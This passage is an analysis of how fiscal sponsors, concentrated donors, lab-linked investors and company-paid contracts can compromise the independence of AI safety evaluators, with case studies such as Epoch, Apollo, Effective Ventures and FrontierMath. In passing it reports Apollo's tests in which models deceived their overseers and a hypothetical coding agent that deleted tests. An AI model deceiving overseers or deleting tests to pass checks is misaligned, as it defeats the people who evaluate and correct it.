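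The project first signs an agreement with the sponsor. Donors then give money to the sponsor and designate it for the project, because a foundation can give to a charity much more easily than to a group without charitable status. The sponsor keeps a fee and either pays the project's bills with the rest or passes it on as a grant. It answers to regulators for how the project spends the money.

OpenGrants' *Eligibility and Organizational Readiness* cites an American tax ruling that requires a fiscal sponsor to keep control of the funds it receives, limit them to its own charitable purposes and hold records to prove it. Northeastern University School of Law (2025) warns that a sponsor risks its tax exemption if it neglects these duties and the project spends money on non-charitable purposes. So researchers can't negotiate for the final say over their own budget, even with a friendly sponsor.

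Most sponsors use one of two models. In the comprehensive model, the project becomes part of the sponsor, which has complete authority to run it, according to *What Is Fiscal Sponsorship* (2012), a guide by the law firm Adler & Colvin. *The Models*, a summary from the standard handbook on sponsorship, adds that the sponsor takes on the project's liabilities and generally employs its paid staff.

In the pre-approved grant model, the project is a separate legal entity. Nonprofit Law Blog's *A Deeper Examination Model C Fiscal Sponsorship* describes how the sponsor vets the project, signs a grant agreement with it, collects donations and then grants them to the project.

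| | Comprehensive | Pre-approved grant |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form of the project | Part of the sponsor | Separate entity |
| Employer of the researchers | Sponsor | Project |
| Signs the access agreement with Norvane | Sponsor | Project |
| Likely first target of a lawsuit | Sponsor | Project |
| Sponsor's main power over a paper | It can forbid staff to release it | It can stop the next payment |

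The grant model gives researchers more freedom to publish, but they have to run payroll and buy insurance themselves. Less commonly, the sponsor wholly owns a limited liability company that runs the project. This helps protect the sponsor from the project's debts and lawsuits, so a cautious sponsor might accept a riskier paper.

### What a sponsor can stop

Under the comprehensive model, a sponsor can refuse a grant, since the donor is legally giving to the sponsor. It can withhold money, even for a purchase the donor has approved. As the employer, it can dismiss the researchers or tell them not to publish.

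The sponsor might do the last of these even if it had no wish to protect Norvane, because it would be the defendant if Norvane sued over the paper. A lawsuit over one team's work could use up money meant for others, as it could have at ARC before METR left, and the board could reasonably decide that one paper isn't worth that risk.

Some sponsors also have their own interests. Propel Nonprofits' *Fiscal Sponsorship Guide for Hosts* (2024) tells charities to consider their relationship with a project's funders, and any conflicts of interest, before agreeing to sponsor it. Researchers should ask the same questions about a sponsor. One that specialises in AI safety will understand the work, but it may depend on the same few foundations as its projects, or host another group that needs Norvane's cooperation. *Founder Toolkit*, a March 2026 guide for people starting AI safety organisations, also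 lists a generalist sponsor, Players Philanthropy Fund, which has more than 600 projects. A generalist probably has less to lose from offending a frontier lab, but it is also less likely to understand why a paper matters.

A funder can put pressure on a project through its sponsor. In January 2025 the Wellspring fund asked a sponsor, Allied Media Projects, to return a new $250,000 grant meant for the advocacy group 18 Million Rising. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How a Single Instagram Post Cost One Nonprofit* connects the request to a statement the group posted in October 2023. Allied Media Projects was the grant's legal recipient, so 18 Million Rising could not have refused the request on its own.

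There appears to be no documented case of a fiscal sponsor blocking an adverse AI safety finding. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a sponsor could stop a paper in a private conversation with its own employees, and sponsorship agreements are rarely public. But sponsors don't sell AI models, so they have less reason than a lab to fear the results. The better-documented dangers are that a sponsor runs into legal trouble or runs out of money.

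### Epoch AI and Apollo Research

Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, sponsored both Epoch and Apollo. It took on Epoch in 2022, the year Epoch was founded. At the end of 2024 it still held $1.4 million for Epoch and $1.9 million for Apollo, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025).

In its advertisement for new projects, Rethink Priorities promised that founders would keep their autonomy and authority over decisions. According to its accounts, however, when a donor or project grants it "variance power", Rethink Priorities legally owns the money and has ultimate authority over its use. Both can be true, because an owner can leave decisions to someone else for years. Rethink Priorities' legal authority would matter only in a dispute, and neither group has reported one.

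Apollo was able to publish findings that could embarrass AI labs while Rethink Priorities was its fiscal sponsor. In December 2024, it published tests in which leading models, including OpenAI's o1, deceived their overseers. But the paper did no obvious harm to Rethink Priorities, so it doesn't show how the sponsor would have treated a finding that threatened its own money or reputation. Having a sponsor also didn't ensure that projects disclosed their funding. Epoch was still a sponsored project when the mathematicians who had contributed to FrontierMath were surprised to learn that OpenAI had funded it.

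Epoch AI has since become a separate charity. Before accepting a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes, and it no longer has a fiscal sponsor that could overrule its decision.

Apollo's exit was more complicated because it left to become a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose but can take investors' money. Charitable assets can't simply pass to investors, so Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to take, then bought it from the nonprofit at that price (Apollo Research, 2026). The remaining charitable money stays with the nonprofit's mission. A team that expects to become a company can therefore expect to pay for the intellectual property it developed under the nonprofit.

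### Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that hosted much of the effective altruism movement. Its projects included the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate. It had taken money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022.

The bankruptcy estate wanted the money back, and in December 2023 Robinson announced that the two charities had paid it $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid $4.2 million of this, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), which leaves about $22.5 million for the American one. Effective Ventures said it had used only FTX's own money and money from donors who had agreed to this. But for a year its projects, including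 any that had never received FTX money, had belonged to a charity with a large unsettled claim against it.

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, found that the British trustees had acted quickly and diligently after FTX's collapse, but it was less satisfied with how the charity had handled conflicts of interest before then. One trustee was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another advised its grant fund, so it wasn't always clear which organisation they were acting for. The charity only began requiring new trustees to disclose potential conflicts in October 2022, a month before the bankruptcy. The inquiry found no evidence that either trustee had acted against the charity's interests. Still, a project with findings damaging to FTX would have had to rely on a board with two members from FTX's philanthropy.

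Robinson (2023) also said in *EV updates* that Effective Ventures would turn all its projects into independent organisations, partly because the past year had made the drawbacks of centralisation much clearer. Jeff Kaufman commented on the post that sharing a legal entity either makes bold projects too cautious or exposes cautious ones to too much risk.

Effective Ventures expected the separation to take one or two years. Giving What We Can finished on 31 August 2024. 80,000 Hours (2025) took until May 2025 and ended up with two new British organisations, one of which owns its intellectual property. The Centre for Effective Altruism was still part of Effective Ventures when it wrote *Building Sustainable Momentum* (2026), its report on 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024) records a $460,000 grant for the British side of that exit, and the foundation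 made another grant for the American side. A five-person project with one office should be able to leave for far less, but few projects of any size set money aside for leaving.

Another commenter, Ryan Carey, asked what would happen to hosted groups that the sponsor's website didn't list, and gave the Centre for the Governance of AI as an example. The Centre had left Oxford in 2021, but if Carey was right, it was still legally part of another organization, though apparently a much less strict one.

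### When the sponsor closes

Open Collective Foundation sponsored more than 600 projects in the United States, mostly small community groups. On 28 February 2024, Strode told them in *ANNOUNCEMENT* (2024) that the foundation would dissolve at the end of the year. The foundation had tripled in size during the pandemic without building the systems to cope. In an email to the projects, it added that its business model couldn't support its services and the fees it paid to the company that ran its software.

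The projects had 16 days before the foundation stopped accepting donations. They could employ people until 30 June and had until 30 September to spend or transfer their money. They could close, find another sponsor or move to another charity. Open Collective, the software company, warned that one possible new host, a sister organisation for open-source projects, wasn't a charity of the same type, which might limit what the foundation could transfer to it and which donors could give to it.

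Many projects found new homes or became charities themselves, but Acuay and Westdijk (2024) acknowledged in *An update from Open Collective Foundation's Board of Directors* that many others had to stop operating. None of this was related to what the projects said or published.

The closure of the Federation of Neighborhood Centers in Philadelphia was less orderly. An adviser on its wind-down told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the federation had kept using one group's money to pay for another's work until it could no longer cover the gap. WHYY's *'We have to save ourselves'* puts the loss at more than $400,000. Groups could not spend money they had raised, and one founder said people had been forced to move house and lay off staff. The federation's chief executive blamed poor management and denied any embezzlement.

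Rethink Charity, which is separate from Rethink Priorities, decided to end its sponsorship programme in 2022. The programme had hosted projects including AI Safety Support. Rethink Charity explained that other sponsors could now do the job as well for a similar price. Projects can't count on finding such a sponsor, especially if they have just published something that makes other charities nervous.

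### The right to leave

Since the law requires a sponsor to control the money, the most useful protection in a sponsorship agreement is the right to move the project. The agreement should let the researchers choose any eligible charity as the new host and require the sponsor to transfer the unspent balance by a fixed date. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one group that left the Philadelphia sponsor in January 2025 did not get its money back until May. With spending of $2 million a year, the five researchers would need more than $600,000 from another source to get through a similar delay.

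Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* recommends listing everything that will move to the new host, including equipment, mailing lists, intellectual property and contracts. For the Norvane project, the list should include the test data, the code, the model's saved outputs, and the project's name and website address. The blog also warns that some contracts forbid transfer to a new host. As at a university, the access agreement may forbid it, so the researchers should settle with Norvane, before the tests begin, whether the agreement can be transferred.

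A sponsorship agreement should include the same publication rule that suits an independent charity, with a deadline of perhaps 15 days for legal advice. Most sponsors could accept a duty to release a disputed paper to its authors, because this lets them avoid the risk without suppressing the finding.

The researchers should read the sponsor's audited accounts before signing. Rethink Priorities' accounts list the balance held for each project, $6.6 million in total, and exclude that money from the funds available for general spending. A sponsor that can't produce such figures may not know whose money it is spending, though having them doesn't guarantee that a project's money is safe.

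### Fourteen percent or a charity of one's own

Rethink Priorities' fees for new projects typically start at 14 percent, according to its *Special Projects* page. That is $280,000 of a $2 million budget, which leaves $1.72 million for the research. If the sponsor instead charges 14 percent of what the project spends, the fee is about $246,000. Open Collective Foundation, which went out of business, charged 8 percent according to Code for America's *2023 Network Announcements and Reflections*, or $160,000 on the same budget.

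An organization can instead pay for the same services directly. The first column below is a rough guess at what they would cost an independent charity with a $2 million budget. The second shows what Rethink Priorities paid for them in 2024, when its total spending was about ten times that budget.

| Cost | Independent charity (assumed) | Rethink Priorities, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations manager, with taxes and benefits | $150,000 | Not listed separately |
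| Accounting | $25,000 | $26,481 |
| Legal fees | $25,000 | $73,427 |
| Insurance | $15,000 | $64,137 |
| Payroll and personnel services | $20,000 | $350,337 |
| Compliance and filing | $10,000 | $67,442 |
| **Total** | **$245,000** | |

On these assumptions, independence saves at most $35,000 a year, and nothing if the sponsor charges the lower fee. The first year would cost more because of the legal work of registering. Registration could also be slow. Luthien, an AI safety nonprofit, was still waiting for the tax authorities to approve deductible donations when it decided to become a company. A sponsor can start hiring at once, and Rethink Priorities also handles visas.

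Sponsorship becomes more expensive relative to independence as a project grows, because a percentage fee rises with the budget while an accountant's bill hardly does. On a $5 million budget, a 14 percent fee would be $700,000, probably well above the cost of a small operations team, although Rethink Priorities says its fees vary with scale. A new project will often do best to start with a sponsor and leave once it can afford its own staff, as Epoch did.

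But the table includes only $25,000 for lawyers, which covers 50 hours at $500 an hour. If Norvane sued, the $35,000 saved by going independent would pay for another 70 hours.

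## Dependence on a few donors

An AI safety charity that has left its university or fiscal sponsor still needs someone to pay its salaries, usually a foundation. Coefficient Giving gives more to AI safety than all the other large donors combined. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and under that name it became the Future of Humanity Institute's biggest donor.

### Influence without editing

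Most grants last no more than a few years, and donors can decline to renew them without giving a reason. A group that must soon reapply has an incentive to avoid annoying its donor, even if the donor has never complained.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article, quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety project, as saying the field has "effectively one big funder". Coefficient Giving had declined his request for $1 million. He also complained of six-month grants with no contact in between, which left him living on his own money. As a rejected applicant he is not neutral, and the refusal may have been sensible, because the labs had meanwhile released tools similar to his. Even so, any applicant with only one plausible funder has an incentive to please it.

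Donors also choose topics. In early 2025 the foundation published a call for proposals that listed the technical research it most wanted to fund. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says this helped raise its spending on technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, when it made more than 200 grants in the area. The grantees may have been free to report whatever they found, but the foundation had a large influence on what they studied.

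In the letter, chief executive Alexander Berger warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. Yet according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a hiring notice from May 2026 described plans to find gaps in the field, recruit founders and start organisations to fill them. One new employee would direct more than $30 million in the first year. An organisation that starts this way is likely to share its funder's view of the problem.

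Dependence on one foundation can have benefits. In 2019 the foundation gave $250,000 to a students' side project that grew into MATS, a training programme that now takes around 100 people at a time. Few other philanthropists were interested in AI safety when the foundation began funding it, and the field would probably be much smaller if it had waited for them. But a mistaken assumption by the foundation can now affect hundreds of projects.

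### Where the money comes from

The best current figures are in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, though many of the figures are guesses based on public information.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
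| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |
| Smaller funds | about $20 million | at least $10 million |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 percent of the money listed in the table for 2025. Its share is expected to fall to about 56 percent in 2026 because other donors' giving is growing faster. The 2025 figure leaves out any grants the foundation didn't publish, and some money may be counted twice because these funders also give to each other. The table also omits governments and the labs' own safety teams.

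The 2026 column is less reliable. Its Longview figure is double the amount Longview moved in the first half of the year, and Berger wrote in March that Coefficient Giving's AI grants might not rise dramatically in 2026.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives a much lower share, 30 to 40 percent of all tracked funding since 2017. It covers more years and more kinds of funder, so both figures could be right. But it also gives the same total, $336 million, for Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants since 2017 and for its grants to all causes since 2011. The all-causes total can't be correct, because the foundation directed more than $1 billion in 2025 alone.

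Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Other donors provided a little over $200 million of its 2025 total for all causes, leaving about four-fifths from Good Ventures. If Good Ventures funded the same share of its AI grants, Moskovitz and Tuna supplied more than half of the AI safety money in the table's 2025 column.

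### Months of survival

A group can estimate how long it would last if a funder left:

> months of survival = reserves ÷ (monthly budget × lost funder's share)

Suppose a charity spends $6 million a year, or $500,000 a month, and gets 60 percent of that money from one funder. If that funder leaves, the charity is short $300,000 a month. A reserve of $1.5 million would cover the shortfall for five months.

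That may not be enough time to find a replacement. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that operates the discussion site LessWrong. In *An update from Good Ventures*, an online exchange with Moskovitz and others, he recalls six months of delays before Open Philanthropy turned down most of a funding request.

The formula assumes that the other donors stay and that spending doesn't change. If the departure leads a second donor who gives 20 percent to leave too, the gap grows to $400,000 a month and the money lasts less than four months. If the charity instead cuts its spending by a fifth immediately, the gap shrinks to $200,000 a month and the money lasts seven and a half months. But cutting early usually means dismissing researchers who might still be needed to defend a paper.

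Redwood Research, which helped METR investigate OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026, had a more comfortable reserve. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It spent $2.9 million in 2024 and had $6.5 million in assets left. If it could use all of those assets, it could have kept spending at that rate for about 27 months with no income.

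The fall in revenue may have been less serious than it looks. American charities often record a multi-year grant as income in the year the donor promises it, so recorded income can be high one year and little or nothing the next without any donor withdrawing. Redwood's tax filing doesn't name its donors. Anyone using the formula should ask when the cash will arrive and whether the donor can cancel later payments.

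### The FTX Future Fund

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX opened its Future Fund in February 2022, and the fund quickly became one of the main alternatives to Open Philanthropy. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November that year, warning that it probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the collapse removed about $32 million a year from AI safety.

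People who had taken a job or signed a lease because of a promised grant had to find the money elsewhere, at the same time as everyone else in their position. The bankruptcy estate could also try to recover money that grantees had already received, to repay FTX's creditors. Effective Ventures repaid everything it had received in 2022. The estate also sought records of $6.5 million in payments to the Center for AI Safety and tried to recover about $5 million from Lightcone.

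A recovery claim reduces both the reserves and the income in the survival formula. If the charity with $1.5 million in reserve had to set aside $900,000 for such a claim, it would have $600,000 left, enough for two months.

None of this was related to the grantees' findings, but FTX's collapse left surviving groups more dependent on Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz later wrote that FTX's arrival had felt like the start of a wider range of donors, and that its disappearance made him fixate on the problem again.

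### Good Ventures' exit

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a few subjects. These made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grants and less than 10 percent of any one programme. Good Ventures said it had expanded too fast and its leaders wanted to focus on work they believed in and had time to engage with. It apologised to the affected grantees and said the decision didn't reflect the value of their work.

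A cut of less than 5 percent of a donor's giving can be most of a grantee's income. Good Ventures had told affected grantees privately but didn't publish a list of the subjects it was cutting. People discussing the cuts online pieced together a list that included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and "digital minds", which is research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally.

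Habryka called the policy a blacklist. He said Good Ventures had ruled out certain methods, associations and conclusions, even when the people involved were trying to reduce the same risks as the foundation. He argued that Lightcone plainly worked on AI safety, but Open Philanthropy apparently could no longer fund it. He wanted the foundation's staff to judge Lightcone on its results.

Moskovitz replied that he couldn't know every grantee, and didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to defer to it. He felt responsible for what grantees did, and found that the public held him responsible too. He cited a 2019 grant to a group that years later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco prosecutor, in work unrelated to the grant. Many people in the city concluded that Moskovitz had backed Boudin, though he hadn't voted for him. He accepted that cutting in "broad strokes"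 might mean giving up some valuable work. He also objected to the explanation that he was only protecting his reputation, saying that the grants also took energy and attention, caused stress and used up political influence.

The two men therefore agreed on much of what had happened, but disagreed about whether a donor should cut off a useful group because of the community around it. Moskovitz was entitled to decide where his money went, and he spent hours explaining himself to critics, which most large donors wouldn't have done. But his explanation should worry grantees. Good Ventures made this decision rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, so good work and a friendly programme officer may not be enough to keep a group's funding.

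Lightcone had already lost funding before the exit, when Open Philanthropy responded to the earlier funding request by declining to support anything except LessWrong. Habryka says this was a large part of why he stopped working on Lightspeed Grants, a system meant to help other donors give to similar causes. The refusal therefore held back a project that might have made the field less dependent on its dominant funder. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility.

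Habryka also told Moskovitz that the cuts were making other people more cautious. Moskovitz accepted this, said he hadn't intended it and offered to try to reduce it. But he chose to explain fewer individual decisions, since critics used each detail to start another argument. This is understandable, but it probably makes the caution worse, because researchers who don't know a donor's limits will tend to stay well inside them.

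The funding cuts harmed research by making some subjects harder to fund. People studying digital minds had to find new donors. Moskovitz said he still thought the abandoned subjects were valuable and hoped others would pay for them. There is no sign that Lightcone lost its funding over an adverse finding.

Participants also discussed an endowment, a large one-off gift to an independent body that would make its own grants. Moskovitz had once proposed this, but his team persuaded him that the public would still blame him for whatever the body funded. Habryka agreed about the blame, but thought an endowment would have made the field more diverse. It would also have given grantees a funder that Good Ventures couldn't shut down.

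Relations have since improved at least a little. In 2026 Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme with four rounds planned each year, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists Moskovitz among the programme's first funders.

### Donors with stakes in the labs

Several of the same donors have invested in the companies that their grantees assess. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to Anthropic's announcement, the other investors included Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now called Macroscopic) and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences with his wife. The four funders connected to these investors supplied more than 85 percent of the 2025 money in the table, though some of that money came from other donors. Before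 it collapsed, FTX also invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, has close ties to Anthropic, one of the companies it rates. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI's main funder, Tallinn, is an observer on Anthropic's board, and that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. Anthropic consistently comes first in the ratings. That ranking may be correct, and SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. But the newsletter found no published conflict-of-interest policy at SaferAI, which makes it harder for an outsider to trust the ranking.

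Open Philanthropy also has personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that this had influenced the foundation's grants. Karnofsky had already left the foundation by then, so he no longer had a formal say in its grants, though he presumably still knows many of the people who decide them.

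The ties may soon involve much more money. In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which the newsletter estimates could amount to $37.8 billion. They haven't named recipients, but if even 1 percent of that sum went to AI safety, it would be almost as much as Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that placing a charity between an investor and an evaluator doesn't make the evaluator independent. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' backers funded the groups that assessed oil companies. He expects the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former lab employees have sold theirs, but thinks it misses the point because the public has to trust the whole arrangement as well as the individuals in it.

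The comparison with oil is useful but imperfect. An oil investor protecting an investment would be unlikely to fund a campaign to limit drilling, whereas Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could cost Anthropic money. Still, a donor can sincerely want strict rules for the industry and also believe that one company in it is better than the rest. Such a donor might welcome a damning report on OpenAI more readily than one on Anthropic.

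### The UN's AI panel

The United Nations has faced a similar complaint about its scientific panel on AI. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported on 25 September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Ahmed, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. The admission is significant because the panel's usefulness depends on looking neutral, but it isn't evidence that a donor changed the panel's conclusions.

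The panel's founders left room for such a dispute. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that didn't settle how the panel would make its rules of procedure. By contrast, the member states of the UN's climate panel decide its conflict-of-interest policy together.

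Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* criticizes the panel for naming Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as funders without giving amounts, and for not explaining in its report how it protects its independence from industry or governments. Readers therefore can't tell whether one donor provides most of the money.

### Grantees who criticise labs anyway

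Open Philanthropy's staff responded to the suspicion that donors' ties to the labs make grantees reluctant to criticise the labs in public. They listed about 30 links to such criticism by their colleagues and grantees. Six of the links lead to posts by Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and sits on METR's board. Another leads to an article by the researcher Stephen Casper about Anthropic's attempts to understand how its models work internally. Several grantees had also graded companies for a public safety index.

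The list wrongly included two journalists from Vox's Future Perfect section, which Open Philanthropy had never funded. After a reader noticed, the staff withdrew both examples and offered a post by an actual grantee instead. The reader also questioned including Eric Neyman of ARC, the nonprofit where METR began. That example was stronger, because Open Philanthropy had funded ARC and was willing to do so again, although the reader recalled that ARC had for a time avoided its money because of conflicts of interest.

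Even with these corrections, the list shows that some people funded by the foundation criticise labs openly. It can't show how many others keep quiet, because the staff chose examples that were critical. Most of the links also go to social media posts, which take much less work than a long investigation of an unreleased model.

SaferAI's lower scores for Anthropic are better evidence, because they are formal findings against a company in which the main funder had invested. They suggest that a donor's stake doesn't automatically prevent an adverse finding. Going further would require comparing the later funding of grantees who criticised a lab with that of similar grantees who didn't.

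A foundation that wants to reduce AI risk may have little objection when researchers it funds criticize a lab. They probably have more reason to worry if they conclude that a risk is exaggerated, or that the foundation's own strategy is harmful. Habryka has said publicly that Open Philanthropy's grants do more harm than good overall, but he had lost most of its support by then.

### Two rules on gifts from lab employees

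Evaluators have different rules for gifts from lab employees. METR refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It previously excluded only senior decision-makers and kept employees' gifts below half its funding.

Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, accepts such gifts and publishes their share of its revenue. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, updated in November 2026, OpenAI employees provided 6 percent of its revenue in 2025 and Anthropic employees 32 percent, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce also refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits. When it publishes an evaluation, it discloses whether it has received money from the company concerned, its immediate competitors or the employees of either.

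METR's rule is easier to trust because readers don't have to wonder whether an Anthropic engineer's next gift depends on a report about Anthropic. But the rule is expensive, and METR can afford it partly because other donors have committed tens of millions of dollars. A new evaluator that copied it might depend less on AI company employees but more on Coefficient Giving.

Employees' gifts also carry a financial risk. A charity that spends $6 million a year and gets 32 percent of it from one lab's employees would lose $160,000 a month if they all stopped giving. A reserve of $1.5 million would cover that loss for about nine months. Having dozens of small donors instead of one large one protects a charity less than usual here, because these donors' wealth depends on the same share price and a damaging report on their employer might offend many of them at once.

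Transluce discloses a number that readers can judge, whereas METR names many of its donors without saying how much each one gave. METR's list shows that it has received money on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendation, but not whether this was 1 percent of its income or 20 percent. METR's rule doesn't exclude Tallinn's money, because he is an investor rather than an employee.

Donor rules can also miss former employees. Transluce counts donors as lab employees only if they worked for the lab when they gave. Suppose an engineer leaves Norvane with shares worth $5 million and gives $300,000 to the five researchers testing its coding agent. Transluce would not count this gift as employee money, and METR's rule, which refers only to employees, wouldn't clearly forbid it. But if the finding about deleted tests reduced Norvane's share price by 10 percent, the engineer would lose $500,000,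 more than the gift. Donor rules should therefore cover donors' shareholdings as well as their employers.

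## Centres and evaluators paid for by AI companies

Some evaluators and research centres take money directly from AI companies, which is a closer tie than a gift from a company's employee. The risk to their findings depends largely on what the company still controls after it agrees to pay.

| Form of company money | Who chooses the researchers | How the company can stop paying |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payment for an evaluation | The company | End the contract or decline to sign another |
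| Support for a named centre | The centre, which the company has chosen | Decline to renew |
| Grants the company selects | The company, one project at a time | Reject the next application |
| Industry fund run by others | The fund's managers | Leave the fund |
| Government levy | A public body | Get the law changed or leave the market |

The company's control generally weakens from the top of the table to the bottom, but the timing of payments can change this order. A centre that already holds enough company money for five years is less exposed to company control than a fund whose members decide each January whether to contribute.

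### Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. It will attack models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Embedded evaluators can also watch models during training, follow release decisions and question employees.

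Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for AI model evaluation. The $2 billion in Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) is the sum of these investments. It doesn't show how much Accenture will earn from the evaluations, because it isn't the price paid for them.

Spread evenly, $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. A firm of that size could survive losing its evaluation work, while few nonprofits could survive without their largest funder. Accenture also has lawyers and experience of how businesses use AI.

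But Accenture has other business with Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Under an earlier partnership, both companies agreed to invest in a centre that designs Claude products for Accenture's clients. A report that Claude's safeguards are weak could make those products harder to sell, so Accenture would have a reason to soften it even if Anthropic never asked it to.

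Anthropic admits that direct payment is a poor arrangement. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pool of contributors or from government, and that it is paying Accenture itself because neither source exists yet. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that Anthropic called for such funding in June and is discussing trials in which METR and other nonprofits would use their own money. Anthropic deserves credit for the admission, but Accenture's evaluators will still be working for Anthropic as a client.

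According to the same report, Anthropic's other evaluators are at an earlier stage than METR, with less information and narrower rights to publish. Those at the lowest of the three access levels need Anthropic's approval for their reports, so they could depend on the company for their fee, access and permission to publish.

More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on the day of the announcement. The signatories want evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess, and to accept no payment that depends on the findings. Accenture clearly fails the first condition, but nothing suggests that it fails the second.

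In October Anthropic said that an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might meet this definition, since it would survive without Anthropic. But it could still stand to lose a great deal of money, so the letter's condition is the better test.

Some signatories have an interest too. The heads of Transluce and FAR.AI and a member of METR's policy staff signed, and their organisations might want the access Accenture received. Still, accounting offers a good precedent for their concern about other business. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after years of misleading accounts, and Congress then banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they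 audit.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute over company money in AI evaluation concerns FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch published the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning this. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, compared with under 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper the same day.

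The following month a contractor who had worked on the benchmark complained on LessWrong that many contributors had known nothing about OpenAI's role. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said six of the mathematicians had told her they did not know OpenAI would have access that other companies lacked. Most were unsure whether they would have contributed if they had known. Some mathematicians might be glad to help measure AI progress in public but unwilling to give one company a private set of test problems.

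Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch had told some of them that a lab was providing money, but it didn't do so systematically and didn't name the lab.

OpenAI's access also made its score harder to trust. A company that has the questions and answers can train a model on them, or use them to choose between versions of a model. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders could not check this, and a verbal promise is a weak safeguard for a benchmark whose value depends on the answers staying secret. Epoch then arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems. If a model did much worse on those than on the rest, that would suggest it had benefited from seeing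 the others.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it solved about 10 percent of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI's higher score from December doesn't show that the company cheated, because OpenAI had used more computing power and a different version of the model, Epoch used a newer set of problems, and OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score close to Epoch's. But Epoch's test gave customers a better idea of what they were buying, and the result was unflattering to OpenAI, which had commissioned the benchmark.

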